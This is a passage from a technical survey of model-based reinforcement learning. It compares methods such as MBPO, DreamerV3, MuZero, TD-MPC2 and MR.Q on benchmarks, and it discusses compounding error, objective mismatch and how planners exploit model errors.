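5. Return to step 2, and refit the model every 1,000 steps.

With k = 1, the model generates 400 predicted transitions for each real one, and with k = 15 it generates 6,000. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the real data both train the model and supply the stored states where rollouts begin. Even a one-step rollout can therefore begin late in a 1,000-step episode. Many implementations also use real transitions to update the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a typical ratio of 5 to 20 predicted transitions for each real one.

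Janner and colleagues derived a bound for choosing k. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m′ the model's error in the situations the current policy reaches. Both are total variation distances, which are half the sum of the absolute differences. With rewards of at most 1, the true return is at least the return from the branched rollouts minus

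2/(1−γ) · [ γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + k·ε_m′ ].

Each extra rollout step lowers the first term in the brackets by γᵏε_π and raises the second by ε_m′, so a longer rollout tightens the bound as long as ε_m′ is below γᵏε_π. For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.05, the best length is 69 steps. But the amount subtracted is then about 1,690, and no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing about the return.

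The learner can measure its model's error only on data from the old policy. If that error is ε_m, the proof has to replace ε_m′ with ε_m + 2ε_π. This sum is always larger than γᵏε_π, so the best rollout length is zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows as the policy changes. They found that it grows more slowly when the model has more training data, and they cite this result to justify using the model.

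In practice, short rollouts worked best. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at 1 step throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### Training a policy inside the model

DreamerV3 learns from images and trains its policy only on predicted experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train three networks at the same time while the agent collects data. Leaving out many details, the procedure is as follows:

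1. The world model compresses each image into a short code and summarizes the past in a recurrent state. From these it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. It also reconstructs the image, which keeps the code informative.
2. Starting from the codes of stored real experience, the policy acts in the model for 16 steps, without generating any images.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the 16th step. The policy and the critic learn from the predicted trajectories.
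4. In the real environment, the agent takes actions directly from the policy, without looking ahead.

The discount factor is 0.997, so the effective horizon is 333 steps, about 20 times the length of a rollout. A reward 16 steps ahead has a weight of 0.95, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, the model's predicted rewards would make up about 5 per cent of the return and the critic's estimate the rest. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on real rewards from stored trajectories, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for predicted rewards. An agent that learns "in imagination" therefore depends heavily on a value function of the kind that model-free methods learn.

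*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies all the Dreamer versions as background planning, because the planning happens during training. Their predecessor, PlaNet, planned before each action. Dreamer 4, from 2025, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. Dreamer 4 can predict future states in steps of varying size, which makes it fast enough to run in real time (Kim, 2026, *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*). In Minecraft it learned from recorded play, so all its real data had been collected before the policy began to practise in the model.

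### Searching before each action

MuZero uses its model while the agent is deciding what to do. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe this model as predicting only the quantities relevant to planning: the reward, the value of a position and the probability of choosing each action. It never has to reconstruct an image. The agent encodes the current observation, then builds a tree of possible action sequences in the model, extending the most promising branches first. In Atari games it typically extends the tree 50 times per decision. It then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one, and trains the network to predict the search's result.

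The rollouts vary in length because some branches grow deeper than others. In training, however, the network predicts only about five steps ahead along stored sequences of real actions. Real data provide the training sequences and the starting point of each search.

EfficientZero, published in 2021, adapted MuZero to small amounts of data. Its main addition was a loss that trains the model to predict features close to the encoding of the actual next image. Without this loss, the model learns mostly from rewards and search results, which give little information in two hours of play.

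TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It samples several hundred sequences of three actions. For each one, it adds the predicted rewards to an estimate of the value at the end. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones. After a few rounds, it executes the first action and plans again from the next real observation.

### Prediction without rollouts

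A model can also help an agent that never plans with it. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the main benefit of learning a model is that it produces good features, meaning the numbers a network computes from its input before estimating values. Their algorithm, MR.Q, works like this:

1. Take a stored sequence of five real transitions and encode its first state.
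2. Using the recorded actions, predict the features, reward and end-of-episode signal at each later step, feeding each prediction into the next.
3. Adjust the encoder to reduce the errors in these predictions.
4. Train a Q-network and a policy on the features, using only real transitions.

MR.Q's predictions follow only actions the agent actually took, and the Q-network receives no predicted transitions. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies MR.Q as model-free for this reason and contrasts it with Dreamer and TD-MPC2.

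### Replay as an alternative to a model

Most of these agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they use many times. In 2019, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argued that such a buffer is a kind of model, because it returns a true next state for any state and action it contains. In Sutton's first Dyna maze, every move had a deterministic outcome, so a hypothetical step from the model was the same as a real step replayed from memory.

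Unlike a replay buffer, a neural-network model can predict the results of actions the agent hasn't tried, though the predictions may be wrong. Even a one-step rollout in MBPO uses these predictions, because it starts from a stored state but takes the current policy's action. This may be why a single step gives much of the benefit.

Fujimoto and colleagues, building on earlier work, prove that in one setting a model and a buffer lead to exactly the same values. Suppose the features are fixed and the Q-function is a weighted sum of them. Let Z be the matrix of features for the stored state-action pairs, Z′ the matrix for the pairs that followed them, and R the vector of rewards. A model-based learner fits the rewards and the next features by least squares,

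w_r = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀR and W = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀZ′,

and then adds up the predicted rewards of an infinitely long rollout:

w = w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + … = (I − γW)⁻¹w_r = (ZᵀZ − γZᵀZ′)⁻¹ZᵀR.

The last expression is also the fixed point of TD learning on the same stored transitions. For finite tables, repeated Q-learning on stored data likewise converges to the plug-in solution.

This result is consistent with Tu and Recht, who found that evaluating a policy for a linear system with n state variables takes about n times less data with a model than without one. Their model predicts the n state variables and uses the system's linearity, while the value function has about n²/2 features. A model that predicted those features directly would gain nothing over the model-free method. So a model saves data on evaluation when it uses structure that the value estimate does not.

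The theorem doesn't cover MR.Q itself, which learns its features and uses a non-linear Q-network. When Fujimoto and colleagues undid their changes to the theoretical version, the average score on five simulated robots fell by 1.47, from 1.46 to about zero.

### Two hours of Atari

The best-known test of sample efficiency from images is Atari 100k, the set of 26 games on which Mete and colleagues tested their optimistic agents. The two hours of play per game amount to 400,000 frames. An agent repeats every action for four frames, so it makes 100,000 decisions. The human-normalized score, written here as a fraction instead of a percentage, is

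(agent − random player)/(human − random player).

A few games allow scores far above 1, so papers report the median or the interquartile mean as well as the mean. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all runs.

The benchmark came from the paper on SimPLe, a model-based agent that trained its policy in a learned video model. Van Hasselt and colleagues then outscored SimPLe in most of the games by letting Rainbow, an existing model-free method, learn from its replay buffer more often. EfficientZero, a model-based agent, retook the lead in 2021 with a mean score of about 1.9. Two years later BBF, short for "bigger, better, faster", reached an interquartile mean slightly above human level without rollouts or search. Kim credits its efficiency mainly to deeper and wider networks. But BBF also trains its features by predicting later ones, as MR.Q does, so it doesn't show that an agent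 can do without prediction.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, report some of the highest recent scores for agents that train inside a model. They give existing world models a second thing to predict, the pixels where something is changing. The resulting agents are EADream, based on DreamerV3, and EASimulus, based on Simulus. The table shows human-normalized scores. Peng and colleagues used five seeds, or independent training runs, in their own experiments.

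| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.150 | 0.575 | 0.521 |
| EADream | 1.290 | 0.651 | 0.593 |
| DIAMOND | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 |
| Simulus | 1.609 | 0.737 | 0.913 |
| EASimulus | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |

Breakout, Krull and Assault together account for the whole increase in the mean from Simulus to EASimulus, but EASimulus scores higher in 19 of the 26 games and has a higher interquartile mean. Peng and colleagues describe EASimulus as the first model-based method with an interquartile mean above human level. BBF, a model-free method, had reached that level three years earlier. Their table leaves out both search methods and model-free methods, so it can't show how much using a model helps.

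Scores for the same algorithm also vary between papers. DreamerV3 has a mean of 1.15 here but 0.97 in the experiments of Mete and colleagues, a larger difference than the 0.14 between EADream and DreamerV3. STORM, a transformer world model, averaged 0.76 in those experiments, but *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.14. The agent in that paper learns all 26 games at once and has a mean of 1.10 with half as many parameters as 26 separate STORM models, which saves memory but not samples per game.

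### When a larger model helps

World models in the literature differ greatly in depth and width, which makes it hard to tell whether a new design or just a better size raised the score. Kim kept a simple transformer design fixed and varied its depth from 2 layers to 96, or from about 6 million parameters to 300 million. Each model learned one Atari game from 100,000 recorded transitions. Over eight runs per setting, the error on held-out data followed four patterns:

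| Effect of more layers | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error keeps falling | 12 | Assault, Krull |
| Error falls, then rises | 6 | Amidar, Breakout |
| Error falls, rises, then falls again | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Little change beyond a small model | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |

In Amidar, the best models had 8 to 12 layers, and deeper ones fitted the training data almost perfectly but predicted new data worse. When Kim trained one model on all 26 games, making it larger did not worsen its predictions on any game once it was large enough to fit the training data. The largest joint model had about 1.2 billion parameters. A model trained on a single game was still more accurate than a joint model of the same depth and width.

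Kim then trained policies entirely inside the best single-game models. The policies' median score was 0.770, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert that supplied the data. Choosing the right model depth also improved the policies. In Amidar and Qbert, policies from a 12-layer model did significantly better than policies from deeper ones, while in Demon Attack the deepest model tested produced the best policies.

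These scores aren't comparable with those on the standard benchmark, where the agent has to find the interesting parts of a game for itself. The recorded data came from experts that had trained on hundreds of millions of real interactions. The share of random actions fell from 100 per cent at the start to 40 per cent after 1,000 steps and 20 per cent after 10,000, and averaged only about 9 per cent over the whole dataset. An agent that copied the recorded actions might also have done well. The result still shows that 100,000 well-chosen transitions can contain enough information to build a simulator in which a policy can learn most of the expert's skill.

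### Simulated robots

The clearest early evidence that models save data came from continuous control. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO solved Hopper with the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with 40 minutes. Janner and colleagues averaged results over five trials per task.

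Fujimoto and colleagues compared newer methods, using ten seeds for each in the runs they did themselves. The first row of the table gives scores relative to the model-free method TD3, which is set to 1. The control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000, and the Atari scores are human-normalized.

| Tasks | Decisions per task | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | Best other model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
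| 5 walking and running tasks | 1 million | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| 28 control tasks, joint data | 500,000 | 835 | 783 | 530 | 566 (TD7) |
| The same 28, images | 500,000 | 602 | 492 | 463 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| 57 Atari games | 2.5 million | 2.54 | not tested | 3.74 | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

On the control tasks, MR.Q did better than both methods that use rollouts. But its lead over TD-MPC2 with joint data comes entirely from four tasks with a simulated dog. On the other 24, TD-MPC2 averages 844 and MR.Q 836. DreamerV3 won clearly on Atari, but it has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q. The Atari budget is also 25 times that of Atari 100k, so the result is weak evidence about learning from two hours of play.

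Peng and colleagues also tested control from images, with the same budget, on ten tasks that are among those 28. Averaging over these ten tasks in both papers gives:

| Method | Role of the model | Fujimoto and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | none | 529 | 486 |
| TD-MPC2 | search | 467 | 559 |
| DreamerV3 | training inside the model | 468 | 606 |
| MR.Q | features only | 681 | not tested |
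| EADream | training inside the model | not tested | 724 |

The model-free DrQ-v2 scores 61 points above DreamerV3 in one paper and 120 points below it in the other. DreamerV3's average differs by about 139 points between the two papers, more than three times EADream's lead over MR.Q. Differences in code versions and settings may explain this, but a reader can't use these numbers to decide whether EADream or MR.Q learns faster.

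### Updates, network size and tuning

MBPO needs fewer real interactions than SAC but more computation. It makes 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, while SAC usually makes one, so on Ant it needs 6 to 12 million updates to match what SAC achieves with about 3 million. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) puts the increase at 2.5 to 5 times and adds that the model rollouts slow training further.

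Janner and colleagues checked whether the extra updates alone explained the saving. On Hopper, they gave SAC as many updates per step as MBPO but no model, and it learned only slightly faster than with its usual number of updates. The model therefore helped SAC, but other methods can make good use of extra updates without one. REDQ, a model-free algorithm from 2021, makes 20 updates per step and trains ten Q-networks, using the lower estimate from a random pair of them to limit overestimation. It learned about as fast as MBPO on the same kinds of simulated robot. The model and REDQ therefore solved the same problem in different ways, which is that SAC's value estimates become unreliable when it makes many updates on little data.

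Network size affects the performance of both model-based and model-free methods. Hafner and colleagues report that larger versions of DreamerV3 score higher and need fewer interactions. Model-free methods used small networks for years because larger ones often trained badly. BBF made larger networks work on Atari. SimbaV2, a model-free method from 2025, trains larger networks stably for robot control by keeping its weight and feature vectors at a fixed length. If a paper compares a large world model with a small Q-network from an older study, some of the difference may come from network size.

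Small design choices can matter as much as the model. Fujimoto and colleagues changed MR.Q one part at a time, with five seeds per version. In their Atari tests, removing all the prediction losses lowered the average human-normalized score by 0.78. Keeping the predictions but training the reward prediction with squared error, instead of sorting rewards into categories, lowered it by 0.79. The same change slightly raised the score on the five walking and running tasks. A method tuned on one benchmark can therefore score much better there for reasons unrelated to whether it has a model.

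### How much of the gain comes from the model

Experiments with MR.Q give a rough estimate of how much prediction contributes. Without the prediction losses, MR.Q's average score falls from 1.46 to about 0.9 on the walking and running tasks, from 835 to about 645 on the control tasks with joint data, and from 602 to about 532 with images, so prediction accounts for between a tenth and two fifths of the score in these tests. The effect is largest on the hardest tasks. For the walking dog, the score falls from 916 to 102, well below TD-MPC2's 486. Without prediction, MR.Q still has a higher average than DreamerV3 on all three sets of tasks. On the control tasks with joint data, it leads DreamerV3 by 305 points with prediction and by about 115 without, so those 115 points can't come from learning a model.

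Results with world models also suggest that the features a model learns matter. EADream and EASimulus train the model to predict pixel changes, but the policy never uses these predictions, so the task only affects what the model learns. Removing it still lowered the mean score by about 0.4 on six Atari games.

The evidence that rollouts and search save data beyond this is weaker. MBPO needed far fewer real steps than SAC, but REDQ later did about as well without a model. DreamerV3 has a large lead on the longer Atari test, but the networks being compared also differ greatly in size. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the common benchmarks may be too simple to show a reliable benefit from planning, and that harder problems such as Go may be needed. Experiments from 2026 that add search to MR.Q test this more directly.

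The evidence from these benchmarks suggests that much of the improvement over older model-free agents comes from more updates, larger networks and better-tuned losses, none of which requires a model. Learning to predict adds a further gain that is sometimes large. It remains uncertain how much an agent gains by also trying out new behaviour in its model, because few experiments keep everything else the same.

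## Why an accurate learned model can still give a poor policy

For a finite table, more samples make the model more accurate, and the simulation lemma and its sharper successors show that this accuracy leads to a better policy. With neural networks, model accuracy is much less closely tied to policy quality. A model can predict the next state almost perfectly and still produce a worse policy than a method that uses no model. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

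### Small errors that grow

Suppose a robot has to balance a pole, and any deviation from upright grows by 20 per cent per step unless the robot corrects it. A model predicts the pole's angle one step ahead to within 0.1 degrees. To look further ahead, it has to take its own last prediction as input. Each step then multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds up to 0.1 degrees. For a fixed sequence of actions, the error after H steps can reach

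0.1 · (1.2^H − 1)/(1.2 − 1) degrees,

which is 0.7 degrees after 5 steps, 2.6 after 10 and 19 after 20. This is compounding error. For a one-step error ε and a growth factor L above 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the approximate form εL^H/(L−1).

If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1−L). Whether L is below 1 depends partly on the policy. If the robot pushes back whenever the pole leans, so that deviations shrink by 20 per cent per step, then L is 0.8 and the error stays below 0.5 degrees however long the rollout is. The same model can therefore be accurate enough to simulate a policy that reacts to the pole, but too inaccurate to plan a long sequence of fixed actions.

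To test for compounding error, researchers start the model in a recorded state, feed it the recorded actions and compare its predictions with the recorded states at every step. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) first rescales each state variable to lie between 0 and 1, so that variables with large ranges don't dominate the result.

With neural networks, a rollout that leaves the range of the training data can also produce larger and larger numbers. Ni and colleagues prevented this with layer normalization, which keeps the average and spread of the numbers inside a network fixed. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalization but consistently stayed under control with it, which helps to explain how NEUBAY can use rollouts of hundreds of steps.

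Shortening the rollouts is the usual remedy, but longer rollouts sometimes work better. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that longer rollouts gave better robot policies over the whole range tested. The robots receive a reward only when they succeed, and a longer rollout is more likely to reach a success. The model also has to be accurate enough to support long rollouts. A model trained by a different method began to deviate substantially after 50 steps, and by step 100 its predictions were useless in all three examples from the longest tasks.

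### Better predictions, worse decisions

A more accurate model can lead to a worse policy even for the two-state machine. The true breakdown probability is ½, so an estimate of 0.3 is closer than an estimate of 0.8 and fits a large sample better. But only the estimate of 0.3 would lead the operator to wrongly run the machine fast.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Model training maximizes the likelihood of the next state, but the agent needs a high return. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then ran a planner with each one. Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to produce higher returns, but likelihood on data from the whole state space had no clear relationship with return.

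They also ran the planner with models saved at different points of training. On the cart task, the return peaked and then fell while the error on held-out data was still improving. Choosing the model with the lowest error would have missed the one with the highest return. Saving several models and measuring the return from each therefore directly tests for objective mismatch, though it requires interactions with the real environment.

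In a third experiment, Lambert and colleagues searched for a model with a good likelihood but a poor return. They started from a cart model that gave a return of 176 and changed only its last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters. The return fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The experiment shows that a model with a good likelihood can still give a poor return, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

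As a remedy, they gave more weight to transitions near an expert's path. The planner then needed less data to learn the cart task, but its results became more variable with large datasets. The method also requires the expert's path in advance, which would leave an agent little to learn. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement in *Mismatched No More* by training the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected return. Their practical algorithm follows the bound only loosely. It did about as well as earlier model-based methods overall, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

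If the model can represent the true environment, the mismatch between model accuracy and policy performance disappears as the data grows. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that one-step transitions contain everything an ideal Bayesian learner needs. The mismatch arises when a network can't fit the environment exactly and so has to be more accurate in some places than in others.

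### Training a model to predict values

A model can predict only what matters for planning instead of predicting the next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, gets the average value right even though it never predicts the state that actually follows. A model is value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if applying the Bellman equation once gives the same result in the model as in reality for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

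The larger these sets are, the fewer models qualify. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the limit only the true model is left. So this approach gives up some of the flexibility that makes models attractive. If the rewards change and the state worth 10 becomes worth 20, the true average rises to 10, but the model still predicts 5.

A value-aware loss trains the model to match values. One version, IterVAML, penalizes the squared difference between the average next-state value under the model and in the real environment. MuZero's loss compares the value of a predicted state with the rewards that followed in the real environment plus a later value estimate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that both losses can select the wrong model when the model is stochastic.

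For example, suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The learner draws one next state from the model, compares it with a real one, and applies a penalty of 100 whenever the two values differ. With the correct model, they differ 42 per cent of the time, so the average penalty is 42. A model that always predicts 10 is wrong only 30 per cent of the time, so training favours it, although it overvalues the action by 3.

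The extra penalty on the correct model comes from the model's randomness. Its predicted values have a variance of 21, and subtracting this leaves 21 for the correct model, compared with 30 for the overconfident one. Voelcker and colleagues estimate the variance by drawing several next states from the model, which needs no new real data. They also prove that, under continuity assumptions, some deterministic model can match the average value exactly, so MuZero's use of deterministic models is sound in principle.

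MuZero trains its value function with the same loss, which causes a second problem when the model is random, and the correction doesn't solve it. The loss pairs each predicted state with a real state that may be a different one. In the example, one next state is worth 10 and the other 0, but the loss pulls both values towards the average of 7. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the values separately, by ordinary temporal-difference learning.

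In experiments with simulated humanoids and dogs, correcting the MuZero loss clearly helped on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. A possible explanation is that random predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's mistakes.

### What MuZero's model learns

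A value-aware loss doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimizing a simplified MuZero loss makes the model's values correct for the policy that collected the data. But planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the values are correct for every deterministic policy.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far the model's accuracy extends. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For many action sequences, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

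The error grew steadily with more steps even for the agent's own policy, though it was near zero over short horizons. The error was also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value.

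He and colleagues then let the agent search without guidance from its policy network. On the cart task, this worked much less well with the learned model than with the real rules. On the spacecraft task and Breakout, searching with the learned model failed completely. With guidance, searching in the learned model did better than the policy network alone on the cart and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The policy network therefore both speeds up the search and keeps it close to actions for which the model is accurate.

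The test was harder than MuZero's normal use because He et al. replaced the value network at the end of each branch with random rollouts, and searched up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead, while training had covered only 10, 10 and 5. Their results also don't directly apply to agents such as EfficientZero, which train the model on additional targets.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, and some policies have a high predicted return only because the model is wrong about them. Unlike compounding error, this problem, called model exploitation, can happen in a single step and gets worse as the planner compares more options. The proofs for finite tables control it with the leave-one-out argument, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

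*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better in reality and the other is better in the model. By its main theorem, if a set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable on that set unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. This is because any small change that improves a policy in the model but worsens it in reality creates such a pair, and if no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the theorem covers those too.

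However, the definition counts even a negligible reversal. A second theorem therefore considers only reversals in which both differences in value exceed ε. Let δ be half the sum of the absolute errors in the model's worst row. With rewards between 0 and 1, such reversals are impossible as long as the effective horizon is at most

½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives 11 steps, or γ of about 0.91. To plan with γ = 0.99 and the same ε, δ would have to be about 0.0001. Tolerating reversals of up to 10, a tenth of the largest possible value, raises the required δ only to about 0.001. The bound is tight in the worst case, but many models will do better than it suggests. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, because it depends on the error in the worst row, and there are too many rows to check.

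A practical test is to compare the return the model predicts for the chosen policy with the return the policy actually earns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports this comparison for a method that improves its actions by following gradients through the model. On a task in which a two-link arm must swing upright, the differences were small over three seeds with ten episodes each, probably because the method plans over a short horizon and replans at every step. But replanning also exposes every decision to the model's errors, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes.

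A model can rank policies wrongly even when the gap is small. Suppose running the machine fast broke it 20 per cent of the time, but the model's estimate was 40 per cent. The operator would run the machine slowly, expect a value of 3 and get 3. The test would show no error, although running fast would have been worth 3.57.

The uncertainty penalties from offline learning are one remedy, and collecting new data with the current policy is another. *RENEW* (2026) instead repairs the learned dynamics, using preferences as additional information.

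### When search makes a good agent worse

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that search can fail even when the model is perfect. Imagine a corridor in which one of ten actions leads to the next room and the other nine lead to a dead end. The planner tries 1,000 random action sequences in an exact model and picks the one with the highest value. For A actions, n steps and m sequences, the chance that at least one sequence avoids the dead end is

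1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ.

This is about 0.63 with three steps, under 0.1 with four, and 10⁻⁷ with ten. Even a perfect value function at the end of each sequence doesn't help, because nearly every sequence reaches the dead end and is worth nothing. An agent that chose the action with the highest value at each step would get through every time. Practical methods do better than random search because a policy network suggests some of the sequences, but most still look only about three steps ahead.

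Chang and colleagues then added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q, which normally uses its model only to learn features. The two methods have similar networks and training losses, which makes the effect of search easier to isolate. The researchers measured both models' errors over three steps on 17 tasks, after adjusting MR.Q so its features had the same scale as TD-MPC2's. MR.Q's model had the lower error on 13 of the tasks. But search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 and raised TD-MPC2's on 12.

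Among the 12 tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, the contrast was greatest when a simulated humanoid had to stand up. The values MR.Q used to compare plans were off by about 4 on average, while TD-MPC2's were off by about 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

The cause was overestimation in the value function. With search, the agent collects data using the actions the search selects, but each update of the value function still uses the action the policy network would take in the next state. If the network and the search select different actions, the data contain little information about the network's actions, and overestimates of their value go uncorrected. Chang and colleagues found that adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates on nearly every task. The smallest were on Ant, the four-legged robot, which was also the only task where search helped.

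Using search to compute the updates as well would remove the mismatch, but with the default settings it would take 256 times as many searches. Other researchers have trained the policy network to imitate the search. Chang and colleagues argue that this gives the network an unstable target, because the actions selected by search changed much more during training than the network's own.

Their solution, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and always uses the lowest estimate, both in the updates and when comparing plans. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the truth, compared with 0.6 for the lowest of two. The reduction is small for familiar actions, on which the ten functions nearly agree, and large for unfamiliar ones, so it works like the penalties in offline learning. MRS.Q also drops the random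 noise in MR.Q's actions, normalizes the features differently and gives more weight to predicting the end of an episode.

The next table gives average scores over ten seeds after a million steps. Gym covers the five walking and running tasks on which Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q, and its scores are relative to TD3's. The other scores are returns divided by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without hands.

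| Method | Search | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
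| BOOM | yes | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

MRS.Q has the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but only its lead on HumanoidBench with hands is large. On Gym, its confidence interval overlaps with MR.Q's. On the DeepMind Control Suite, it scores slightly below MR.Q, which doesn't search. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation matters less there because the rewards are frequent and episodes never end early. Scores again vary a lot between papers. TD-MPC2 scores 0.41 on Gym in this table, but 1.04 in the earlier comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues.

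Experiments that change one part at a time, run with five seeds, support their explanation. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score falls by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the DeepMind Control Suite. Increasing the number from ten to 20 makes little difference. The Gym score falls by 0.33 when MRS.Q compares plans using the average of the ten. Using the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raises its average score on all four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.11.

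These tests don't include a version with ten value functions and no search, so some of the improvement over MR.Q may not come from search. Running ten value functions and a search at every step also takes much more computation than MR.Q.

### World models that suit only one policy

Agents such as DreamerV3 learn to play well inside their own world models. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the world models of five agents were good simulators. They trained each agent as usual, froze its final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning procedure. Then they tested the new policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

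| Agent | Original policy in Pong | New policy in Pong | Atari 100k games in which the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

The size of the drop varied. With Simulus, the new policy's score fell only from 31.6 to 30.8 in Freeway, but from 8,220 to zero in Kangaroo. STORM's new policy scored zero in Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,780.

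Lu and colleagues found some of the reasons by watching the models' predictions. The predicted games looked consistent under the original policy, but with a Pong player trained elsewhere, the ball disappeared, reversed direction in mid-air or bounced incorrectly off the paddle. An agent's policy learns together with its model, so it may rarely reach situations where the model fails.

Continual correction could also hide the model's weaknesses. If the policy starts to rely on an error, it soon plays differently in the real game, and the new data help correct the model. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models at different stages and let the policies keep learning. DreamerV3 then ended at −19 or lower, compared with 1 when its model kept learning, and DIAMOND fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. But Simulus did better with a frozen model, and STORM reached 20.0 with a late freeze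 and −7.2 with an early one. Correction therefore explains only part of the problem. These tests, like those in the table, used one training run per agent.

Lu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Kim's, in which policies learned most of an expert's skill inside fixed models of single games. But Kim trained the models on experts' data and chose the best depth for each game, while Lu and colleagues' models learned from whatever their own agents did. A frozen model can evidently be a useful simulator, but a high score from the agent that trained it is not evidence that the model will work as one.

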